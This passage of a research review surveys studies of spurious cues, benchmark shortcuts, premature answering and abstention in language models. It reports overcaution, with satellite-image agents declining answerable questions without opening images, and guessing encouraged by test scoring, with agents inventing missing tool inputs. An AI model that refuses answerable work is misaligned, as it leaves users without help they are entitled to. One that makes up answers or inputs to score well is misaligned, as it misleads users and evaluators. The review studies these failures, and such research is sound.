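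In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A control group saw only predictions. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores for how much the network used concepts that a person had named in advance. Without a warning about spurious cues, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 in the control group and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. After a warning, only those who saw the concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

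*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale.

### Searching for cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava's program, UNMASK, searches text for cues that nobody has named. They ran it on MultiNLI, where earlier researchers had established several cues, so they could check whether it found them.

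In UNMASK, a language model read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". UNMASK removed near-duplicates, had a second language model check that each pattern's code matched its description, and merged patterns that picked out mostly the same examples, which left 172. It then tested whether each pattern correlated with a particular label in one part of the data, repeated the test on another part, and kept the ten best.

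The results so far describe only the data, so the next step checks whether a trained model gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. UNMASK counts the model as using a cue if removing the cue significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.

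BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa, a later model with more training, used six. The result was the same in all three training runs. The table shows five of the cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The next column gives the average change, in percentage points, in the label's probability after the edit.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Used by |
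|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | True | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Undetermined | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | False | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Is" or similar in first, "no" or "none" in second | False | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always" or similar in first, "never" or similar in second | False | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

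Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The cue occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, and the average change was about as large as for ordinary negation, so the test may have had too few examples. The RoBERTa results are stronger evidence, because removing three cues that BERT used changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than three points.

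Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to reweight BERT's training, which raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. For the toxic comments, UNMASK had no identity labels, but its patterns included words for six of the eight identities. Retraining only BERT's last layer on groups built from these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

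On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found strong correlations for words such as "brilliant" and "awful", but the edits showed no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could test. The edits replaced one positive phrase with another, so the model still recognised the sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the finding of no reliance correct, since such words are part of what the task measures.

In the toxic comments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. UNMASK can show that a model uses a cue, but someone who understands the task still has to decide whether the cue is spurious. It also misses cues that are hard to write as code, such as topic and style. In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the right answer. Edits also often removed several cues together, so the measured effect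 of each cue is an upper limit.

### Starting from a model's mistakes

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious cues in the mistakes of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain and suggested the cue for each. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these. A model would make this kind of error if, for example, it called the weather rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the image shows the sun shining.

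For each case, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the images with the cue. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, has 124 cues, each with one original image and ten generated images that contain the cue. The table compares accuracy on these images with accuracy on ordinary questions from the same source tests. Guessing would score 40.7%.

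| Model | Original images (%) | Generated images (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 29.8 | 31.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
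| GPT-4o-mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.4 | 34.4 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

Yang and colleagues chose the original images based on GPT-4o's errors, so its 15.3% score on them means little. Models not used in the selection, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, also scored below chance, which is stronger evidence. The gap between the last two columns probably overstates the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions also differ in other ways.

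Telling the models to look out for misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Further training, known as fine-tuning, helped more. After fine-tuning on generated images, Llama-3.2-11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on original images whose cues it had not seen in that training, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 35.2% to 78.4%. On ordinary questions, however, Llama fell from 73.4% to 56.8% and Qwen from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced both the gain and the loss.

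Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. But in every fine-tuning example, the most obvious cue went with a wrong answer, so a model could have learned to avoid whichever answer the most obvious cue suggests. This rule would also work for unseen cues and fail on ordinary questions, so the fine-tuning may have partly replaced one shortcut with another.

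These 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Later models may do much better, but newer models are not always less susceptible to spurious cues. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL was sometimes markedly more susceptible than the older LLaVA-NeXT, even though Qwen2.5-VL may do better on general tests. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 models and found that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than other design factors.

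Yang and colleagues' method needs correct answers to reveal errors. Many image collections have no such answers, and *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find and name unexpected associations in these collections without a specified classification task.

### When a model is confident in a guess

A common way to catch a language model's false answers is to look for signs of uncertainty. A model that has made something up may assign it a low probability or answer differently when asked again. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that spurious correlations can make these checks fail.

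One study trained small language models on half of 20,000 invented personal profiles, each listing a birth city, employer and four other attributes. A setting called $\rho$ controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute, which was never at $\rho=0$ and nine times out of ten at $\rho=0.9$. The detectors used the model's output probabilities, its attention patterns or a probe on its hidden states. Some worked well at $\rho=0$, but most performed poorly at $\rho=0.9$.

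Suppose a model was not trained on any information about a particular person, but has learned that 90% of people with that surname come from one city. If it names that city with 90% confidence, its confidence is justified. It will still be wrong about one in ten such people, and it will be just as confident about that person as about the other nine. In a related result, Wang and colleagues prove that, within a simplified class of models, any model that generalises well is confident about new cases wherever the correlation is strong.

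They also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Increasing the model size from 100 million to one billion parameters did not help.

Wang and colleagues tested models already in use on questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the subject of a question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and three other models were more confident, and repeated the same answer more often, when this overlap was high. Overlap is a rough substitute for spurious correlation, since true answers also tend to appear in articles about the subject, so some of the extra confidence may have been warranted. But for the two models on which they could run the full set of detectors, GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-30B,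 most detectors did barely better than chance where overlap was highest.

### Fresh questions with old patterns

A model may also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. Some researchers try to prevent this by using a program to generate new questions for each test. CLadder, released in 2023, does this for causal reasoning. Each problem contains a description of which variables affect which others, some probabilities, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment makes recovery more likely.

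In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 questions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 55.5%, close to guessing, and GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason before answering. The higher score may not reflect better causal reasoning, because a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% after training on features such as question length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words like "increase" appeared. For one type of question, the right answer depended only on whether the question contained a "not", and the random forest got all of those right.

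New questions from the same program contain the same patterns, so a model can learn the patterns without having seen the test questions. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably seen little or no CLadder data. The models scored between 52% and 64% at the start, and all scored above 94% after 16,000 examples. CLadder's data have been public since 2023 and have spread widely, so companies may have trained newer models on them, but there is no direct proof.

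The researchers also removed information from the questions. Deleting the background conditions, the description of what affects what, or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different team, commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

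Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned superficial patterns from exposure to CLadder data. Some of their evidence has other possible explanations. Without information about what affects what, a model can still compare the chance of recovery with and without the treatment, which is a reasonable default and often gives CLadder's answer. Some answers also follow from the description alone, without any probabilities. And reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 91.7%, which would be surprising if it had mainly memorised which surface features go with "yes". The CounterBench result is harder to explain without superficial patterns, because GPT-5.5 scored about 50% there with or without reasoning.

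Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping such programs private, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. GPT-5.5's best score on CLadder is 45 points above guessing but only 8 points above the random forest.

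## Answering before there is enough information

Clarke and colleagues deleted probabilities from their causal questions to see whether models could still guess the answers. A similar deletion can test whether a model notices that information is missing and declines to answer. Answering anyway is premature closure. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that studies of medical errors have found this to be the most common cognitive error among physicians.

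To test language models for premature closure, researchers remove something that a correct answer needs, allow the model to abstain, and count how often it gives a definite answer anyway. They also need intact questions, because otherwise a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. A useful measure is the difference

$$s=P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{something removed})-P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{intact})$$

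A model that abstains on 70% of both damaged and intact questions has $s=0$, because it is equally cautious whether or not information is missing. A model that abstains on 40% of the damaged questions and 5% of the intact ones has $s=0.35$. It gives twice as many unwarranted answers as the first model, but its abstentions are much better evidence that information is missing.

### Removing the right option

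Handler and colleagues tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions in each set and mixed the altered questions with the intact ones. The models could pick an option or abstain. In a second round, the researchers added a "safety prompt" instructing the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

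The first two rows of the table show the percentage of damaged questions on which each model picked an option, first without the safety prompt and then with it. The last two rows show rates of premature closure in open-ended medical conversations from two other sets, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
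| MedQA | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 | 78 → 53 | 81 → 65 |
| AfriMed-QA | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 | 74 → 48 | 82 → 66 |
| HealthBench | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 | 45 → 38 | 25 → 19 |
| Adversarial queries | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 | 91 → 82 | 59 → 51 |

Grok 3 improved most with the safety prompt, but it also lost accuracy on the intact questions, so part of the improvement came from abstaining more in general. The other four models picked an option on damaged questions about 18 percentage points less often, and their accuracy on intact questions fell by only 1 point on average, so their extra abstentions were mostly on damaged questions. These models must therefore have had some indication that the options were bad, but without the prompt they often answered anyway.

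However, deleting the right option removes the valid choice but none of the evidence. The patient's history and test results are still in the question, so a physician could reach the same diagnosis without seeing the options. A model may pick a wrong option because it can't identify the diagnosis, or because it treats one of the options as necessarily correct, as an exam candidate would. If the question asks for the best treatment, the second-best may be a reasonable choice once the best is gone. The rates of 55% to 81% on MedQA show how often models accept a bad set of options, which is a real fault but a different one from settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence.

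In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction about their test of 194 questions on findings from Arctic research. Handler and colleagues had compared two different sets of questions, but Wilcox and colleagues gave each model every question in both forms. One form had the right answer, three wrong answers and an option to abstain. The other form replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The table shows how often eight models abstained.

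| Model | Right answer present (%) | Right answer replaced (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 11.1 |

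Astra's 74.1% would suggest good judgement if the adjacent column were not there. The average difference was 5 points, and the difference was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1 after correction for multiple tests.

Ignorance could explain some of this, since a model that doesn't know the finding can't tell whether it is among the options and would be sensible to abstain even on an intact question. But the models did know many of the answers. Sol's scores imply that it answered about 57% of the intact questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, yet it abstained on only 2% of the questions after the right answer was replaced. Astra was right about 92% of the time when it answered an intact question. After the replacement, the share of questions it answered fell only from 37% to 26%, so it presumably switched to a wrong answer on many questions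 it had got right. The wrong answers may have been unusually tempting, since a language model wrote them by altering details of the true finding, such as a number or the direction of a change, and no Arctic specialist checked them.

### Removing the context

The part of Handler and colleagues' study most relevant to premature closure uses 861 conversations from HealthBench, a set of realistic health queries with scoring criteria written by physicians. In 181 of these, physicians had judged that the model needed more context but saw no sign of danger. Another 180 lacked context and were potentially urgent. Of the rest, 250 had enough context to answer and 250 called for some expression of uncertainty.

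The rate of premature closure ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1 on the questions without a danger sign, and from 5% to 36% on the potentially urgent ones. Handler and colleagues suggest that models respond to explicit signs of risk but overlook missing context when a case seems harmless, perhaps because training emphasizes urgency more.

The two ranges come from different criteria, though. On a question without a danger sign, a model failed if it answered directly without asking for more information. On an urgent question, it failed if it gave advice without appropriately directing the patient to urgent care. A model that told everyone with chest pain to go to hospital, and never asked a question, could pass all the urgent cases. The gap therefore doesn't show that models are better at noticing missing context when a case is urgent, since they may just have learned to recommend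 emergency care.

A direct answer to a mild complaint also may not always be a mistake, since a reply that covers the likely causes and explains when to see a doctor may serve the patient as well as a question would. The 73% to 96% figures are good evidence that these models seldom ask questions, but weaker evidence that their answers did harm.

The safety prompt lowered the rate over all 861 conversations by 4 to 8 points. Its effect may have been limited because it instructed models to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty when they lacked information, but not to ask for that information. On questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of cases on average, with or without the prompt, so it did not make them unhelpful.

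The 191 adversarial queries come from HealthBench Professional, where physicians wrote them to provoke unsafe answers. One is the appendicitis case with its instruction to write discharge notes. The rates without the safety prompt ranged from 59% to 91%, but these queries often test whether a model will follow a dangerous instruction, so they are weaker evidence about whether models answer without enough information.

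GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the open-ended replies. Their agreement on premature closure was 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main results use the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench. That ranking may be correct, but a judge from outside the five would have made it more convincing.

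Arithmetic problems avoid most of these difficulties, because it is clear when they cannot be solved. QuestBench includes school-level problems with a single variable removed, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs them with intact versions. If a problem leaves out the price of an apple, for example, the bill cannot be calculated, so any definite answer must rely on an invented number.

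AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, combines 20 datasets. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 of its prompts, of which 44.7% had no answer. Some of these leave out a premise, while others rest on a false one or ask about something nobody knows, so an overall score does not measure how models handle missing information specifically. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

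A model can also detect that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a response identifies the missing condition and whether the final answer is an abstention. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a model that doesn't detect the missing information needs to get better at checking what a problem requires, while one that detects it and then makes up a number needs to act on what it has already written.

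### Revealing a case in stages

The model receives all the information at once in these tests, so none of them records when it commits to an answer. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) divided 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital into up to five sections, beginning with the presenting symptoms, followed by the patient's history and examinations. Two psychiatrists read each note and marked the earliest section by which they had enough information for a diagnosis. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether the full note was sufficient, and a third psychiatrist settled the rest.

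In one experiment, Presacan and colleagues gave the models the whole note and told them to abstain if it did not support a reliable diagnosis. They repeated this five times for four of the models. The table shows how often each abstained.

| Model | Insufficient notes (%) | Sufficient notes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 31.1 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
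| Mistral-3.1-24B | 76.0 | 58.3 | 17.7 |
| Med42-v2-8B | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.4 diagnosed 70% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral diagnosed far fewer of them, but it also gave no diagnosis for most of the patients whose notes were sufficient, and it separated the two groups only slightly better than GPT-5.4. Med42, a medical model, hardly separated them. Only about a tenth of the notes were insufficient, so these estimates are fairly rough.

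In the staged version, a model saw the first section and could diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. Asking revealed the next section, while diagnosing ended the case. When the prompt simply requested a diagnosis, the vast majority of diagnoses came before the point the psychiatrists had marked. In cases where the psychiatrists wanted more information after the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for it more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth of the time. Telling the models to diagnose only on sufficient evidence made premature diagnoses much rarer, but many patients then never received a diagnosis.

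The first of those prompts may make the models look hastier than they are. Under it, they had to give a diagnosis and its code at every stage, though they were told that more information might follow, so a model that offered a provisional diagnosis was following instructions. The judge, again GPT-5.4, was instructed to treat phrases like "working diagnosis" as a commitment, although psychiatrists form working diagnoses too. A model whose case ended there had no chance to revise its diagnosis. The second prompt is a fairer test, and some models still diagnosed too early under it.

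Presacan and colleagues also found that premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time. This doesn't show that waiting would have helped. A model that diagnoses at the first section is on time only if that section contained enough information, and patients who can be diagnosed from the first section may be the easiest to diagnose.

*TCM-DiagCommit* (2026) presents cases from traditional Chinese medicine in three stages and asks the model to choose a syndrome and decide whether to commit to it. On a difficult subset, models committed in 1% to 14% of cases at the first stage and in 45% to 81% at the second. Between 74% and 78% of their commitments were wrong. The problem was mostly overconfidence about a task the models could not do, rather than haste. Their top choice was right only 27% of the time even after they had seen all three stages, so waiting for the third stage would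 have prevented few of the errors.

### Whether models ask the right question

In these staged tests, the model receives the next piece of evidence regardless of what it requests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark without this help. A second language model holds the case file and releases a finding only if the model being tested requests it, so a model that doesn't order a scan won't see the result.

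Agents on office tasks vary widely in whether they ask the user for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each model 100 times on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. The tasks come from a collection in which some gaps are harmless, so an ideal agent would not ask in every run.

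Instructions alone do not seem to fix the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their remedy is a training reward for useful questions. If $q$ is the query, $r$ the user's reply and $y^*$ the right answer, the reward depends on how much likelier the reply makes that answer under a fixed reference model:

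$$\log p(y^*\mid q,r)-\log p(y^*\mid q)$$

The model receives little reward for asking "Could you tell me more?" if the user's reply is equally vague. A second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking every time.

Two benchmarks test whether agents ask for the information they need. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, and withheld some of the facts. The first plans of four leading models were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. Tang and colleagues also withheld similarly worded facts that made no difference to the best plan. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were poor at choosing questions whose answers could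 change the plan.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain from receiving the information they requested. When the task's goal was unclear, their success rate would rise by about 15 points. Agents also succeeded less often when background information was missing than when it was ambiguous, and the requested information would narrow that gap by 3.1 points, to 5.3. The same gap was much larger for constraints, and the requested information would leave it almost unchanged, at 33.6 points.

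*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to make up missing inputs for their tools instead of asking the user. Its own tests pair each task where the agent should hold back with a similar task where it should act, for the same reason that Wilcox and colleagues paired their questions.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and the peer-reviewed *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p$ points from answering and zero from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine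 gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, an error costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a confidence of 0.4 would expect +0.4 points from answering without the penalty. With it, the expected score is

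$$0.4-0.6\times 3=-1.4$$

so the model should abstain.

The same arithmetic applies to asking the user a question. Suppose asking deducts 0.1 points and the reply would raise the model's confidence to 0.9. Asking and then answering has an expected score of $0.9-0.1\times3-0.1=0.5$ points, which is better than abstaining. Without the penalty for errors, the expected score would be 0.8, still twice that of guessing at once. But most tests end with the model's first reply, so a question scores zero however useful it would have been. Penalising errors on such a test would teach a model to abstain, but would still not reward it for asking.

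Some experimental evidence supports the incentive account. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models that received a moderate training reward for "I don't know" gave significantly fewer wrong answers, without a severe loss of performance, especially among the larger models. This shows that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but not that ordinary grading caused the guessing. Grading is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sol and Astra come from the same company and presumably face much the same tests, yet on the intact Arctic questions one abstained 0.2% of the time and the other 63%.

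Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone, so their account also leaves out mistakes that depend on something the user did not say, as they acknowledge. If a parent mentions a child's stomach ache and the model gives accurate advice about stomach bugs, the reply contains no falsehood, but it is premature because the child may have something else.

### Abstaining before looking

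A model that has learned to avoid errors may give up too soon. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answer questions about land-use changes by examining satellite images, and they can reply that the evidence is insufficient. Twelve of the questions could not be answered. Ten models gave that reply in at least 30 of 36 attempts at these questions, much better than in the medical tests, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

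Three of the newest models also abstained on many questions that did have answers. On questions that required recognising something in the images, GPT-6.1 Sol abstained in 30% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 39% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%. They usually abstained after two or three tool calls, without opening an image, but made five to ten calls when they answered. The evidence was often good enough to answer. Of the 25 questions that Astra declined on all three attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 correctly every time.

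An agent that reports insufficient evidence without opening the images has also reached a conclusion too early, because it doesn't know what they show. Scores that count abstention as the safe choice would reward this behaviour.

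## Measuring when a reasoning model settles on its answer

The satellite-image agents gave up before looking, which was easy to see from their short lists of tool calls. It is harder to tell when a reasoning model that already has all the information settles on an answer, because the model may keep writing long after its answer has stopped changing, and the text alone doesn't show when that happened.

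Researchers can find when a reasoning model settles on its answer by making an early exit after each sentence of its reasoning. They first let the model write its full chain of thought. Then they copy the text up to the end of the first sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning and an opening such as "The final answer is", and record what the model writes next. They repeat this with the text up to the end of the second sentence, the third, and so on. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can also plot how likely it was at each point to give the answer it eventually reached.

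Suppose a model is asked how much it costs to buy at least 20 pens from a shop that sells them only in packs of six, at $4 a pack. The table shows an invented reasoning trace and, at several points in it, the probability that the model would give each of two answers if it had to answer then.

| Sentence just written | $12 | $16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. (No reasoning yet) | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 1. Twenty pens is a little over three packs. | 0.74 | 0.14 |
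| 2. Three packs cost $12. | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 3. But three packs hold only 18 pens. | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 4. So she needs a fourth pack, which makes $16. | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 5. Four packs hold 24 pens, which is enough. | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 6. Wait, 4 times 4 is 16, yes. | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The forced answer is $12 up to sentence 2 and $16 from sentence 3 onwards. If settling means the last change of answer, the model settled at sentence 3, although it gave $16 a probability of only 0.48 there. If it means the largest jump in the probability of $16, the model settled at sentence 4, where the probability rose to 0.97. Under both definitions, the last two sentences made no difference to the answer. The model settled before it finished writing, but not prematurely, because it had already completed the calculation.

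### How much text follows the last change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the last change of answer. If $A_i$ is the forced answer after sentence $i$ of $n$, the last change comes just after sentence

$$t^*=\max\{\,i<n : A_i\neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

In the pen trace, $t^*=2$. The experiments covered four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving maths problems with short numerical answers, writing a search query, and picking one tool from a list.

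Forced answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so Datta and colleagues also computed a smoothed version, in which a new answer counts only once the model has given it for several sentences in a row. The table shows smoothed results for two of the models. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time.

| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed (%) | Qwen3-4B: tokens after last change | gpt-oss-20b, high effort: answer never changed (%) | gpt-oss-20b, high effort: tokens after last change |
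|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0 | 867 | 63.6 | 713 |
| Maths | 23.5 | 1,193 | 14.6 | 1,438 |
| Search query | 63.0 | 107 | 97.3 | 63 |
| Tool choice | 98.8 | 856 | 96.1 | 678 |

For Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed on only 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 760 is roughly the plain average of the model's four figures in the table, so tool choice has a quarter of the weight, even though the answer changed in only about a dozen of its 1,000 traces. Without smoothing, the average would be about 549. These averages seem to leave out the traces in which the answer never changed, where all of the reasoning came after the model had settled.

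The reasoning still greatly improved accuracy on some tasks. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 15 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions and 60 points lower on the maths problems.

To see how much text a developer could save, Datta and colleagues trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the current forced answer was already the final one, and stopped the model when the probe was confident enough. A single probe trained on all the tasks saved 533 tokens on multiple-choice questions with a loss of 2.0 points, and 502 tokens on maths with a loss of 1.3 points. Stopping at random saved about as many tokens on multiple-choice questions but lost 4.5 points. Larger savings on maths brought larger losses. The paper's text gives a loss of about 4% for a saving of 1,000 tokens, but its detailed results show a loss of 7.7 points at 861 tokens and 19.2 points at 1,048.

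On three harder tests, 33% to 67% of the tokens came after the answer last changed. The share was lowest for competition maths and highest for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model answered only 5% of those questions correctly, so an answer that has stopped changing can easily be wrong.

### Whether a single sentence decides the answer

The last change gives a date for settling but doesn't measure how much each sentence contributed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated this from the jump in probability. If $p_i$ is the probability of the eventual answer when the model has to answer after sentence $i$, the weight of that sentence is

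$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1}$$

The sentence with the largest jump in probability is called the commitment boundary. Every trace has a largest jump, even if the probability rises gradually, so the boundary is only meaningful if that jump stands out. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

This measure attributes the whole jump to the sentence where it occurs, even if earlier sentences made it possible. In the pen trace, sentence 3 identifies the mistake, but sentence 4 has the larger weight.

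Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five and then forcing an answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and cut the trace there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. When they changed half of the numbers instead, the figures were 27% and 72%.

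They describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because a model given errors before the boundary saw no later text that might have corrected them, while a model given errors after the boundary still had the sound reasoning before it. Even so, heavy changes to the later text altered the answer in 28% of runs. Mistakes in the later text can evidently affect the answer, although the original text may have had little effect.

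Phrases that sound like second thoughts are a poor guide to whether the model has settled on its answer. Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

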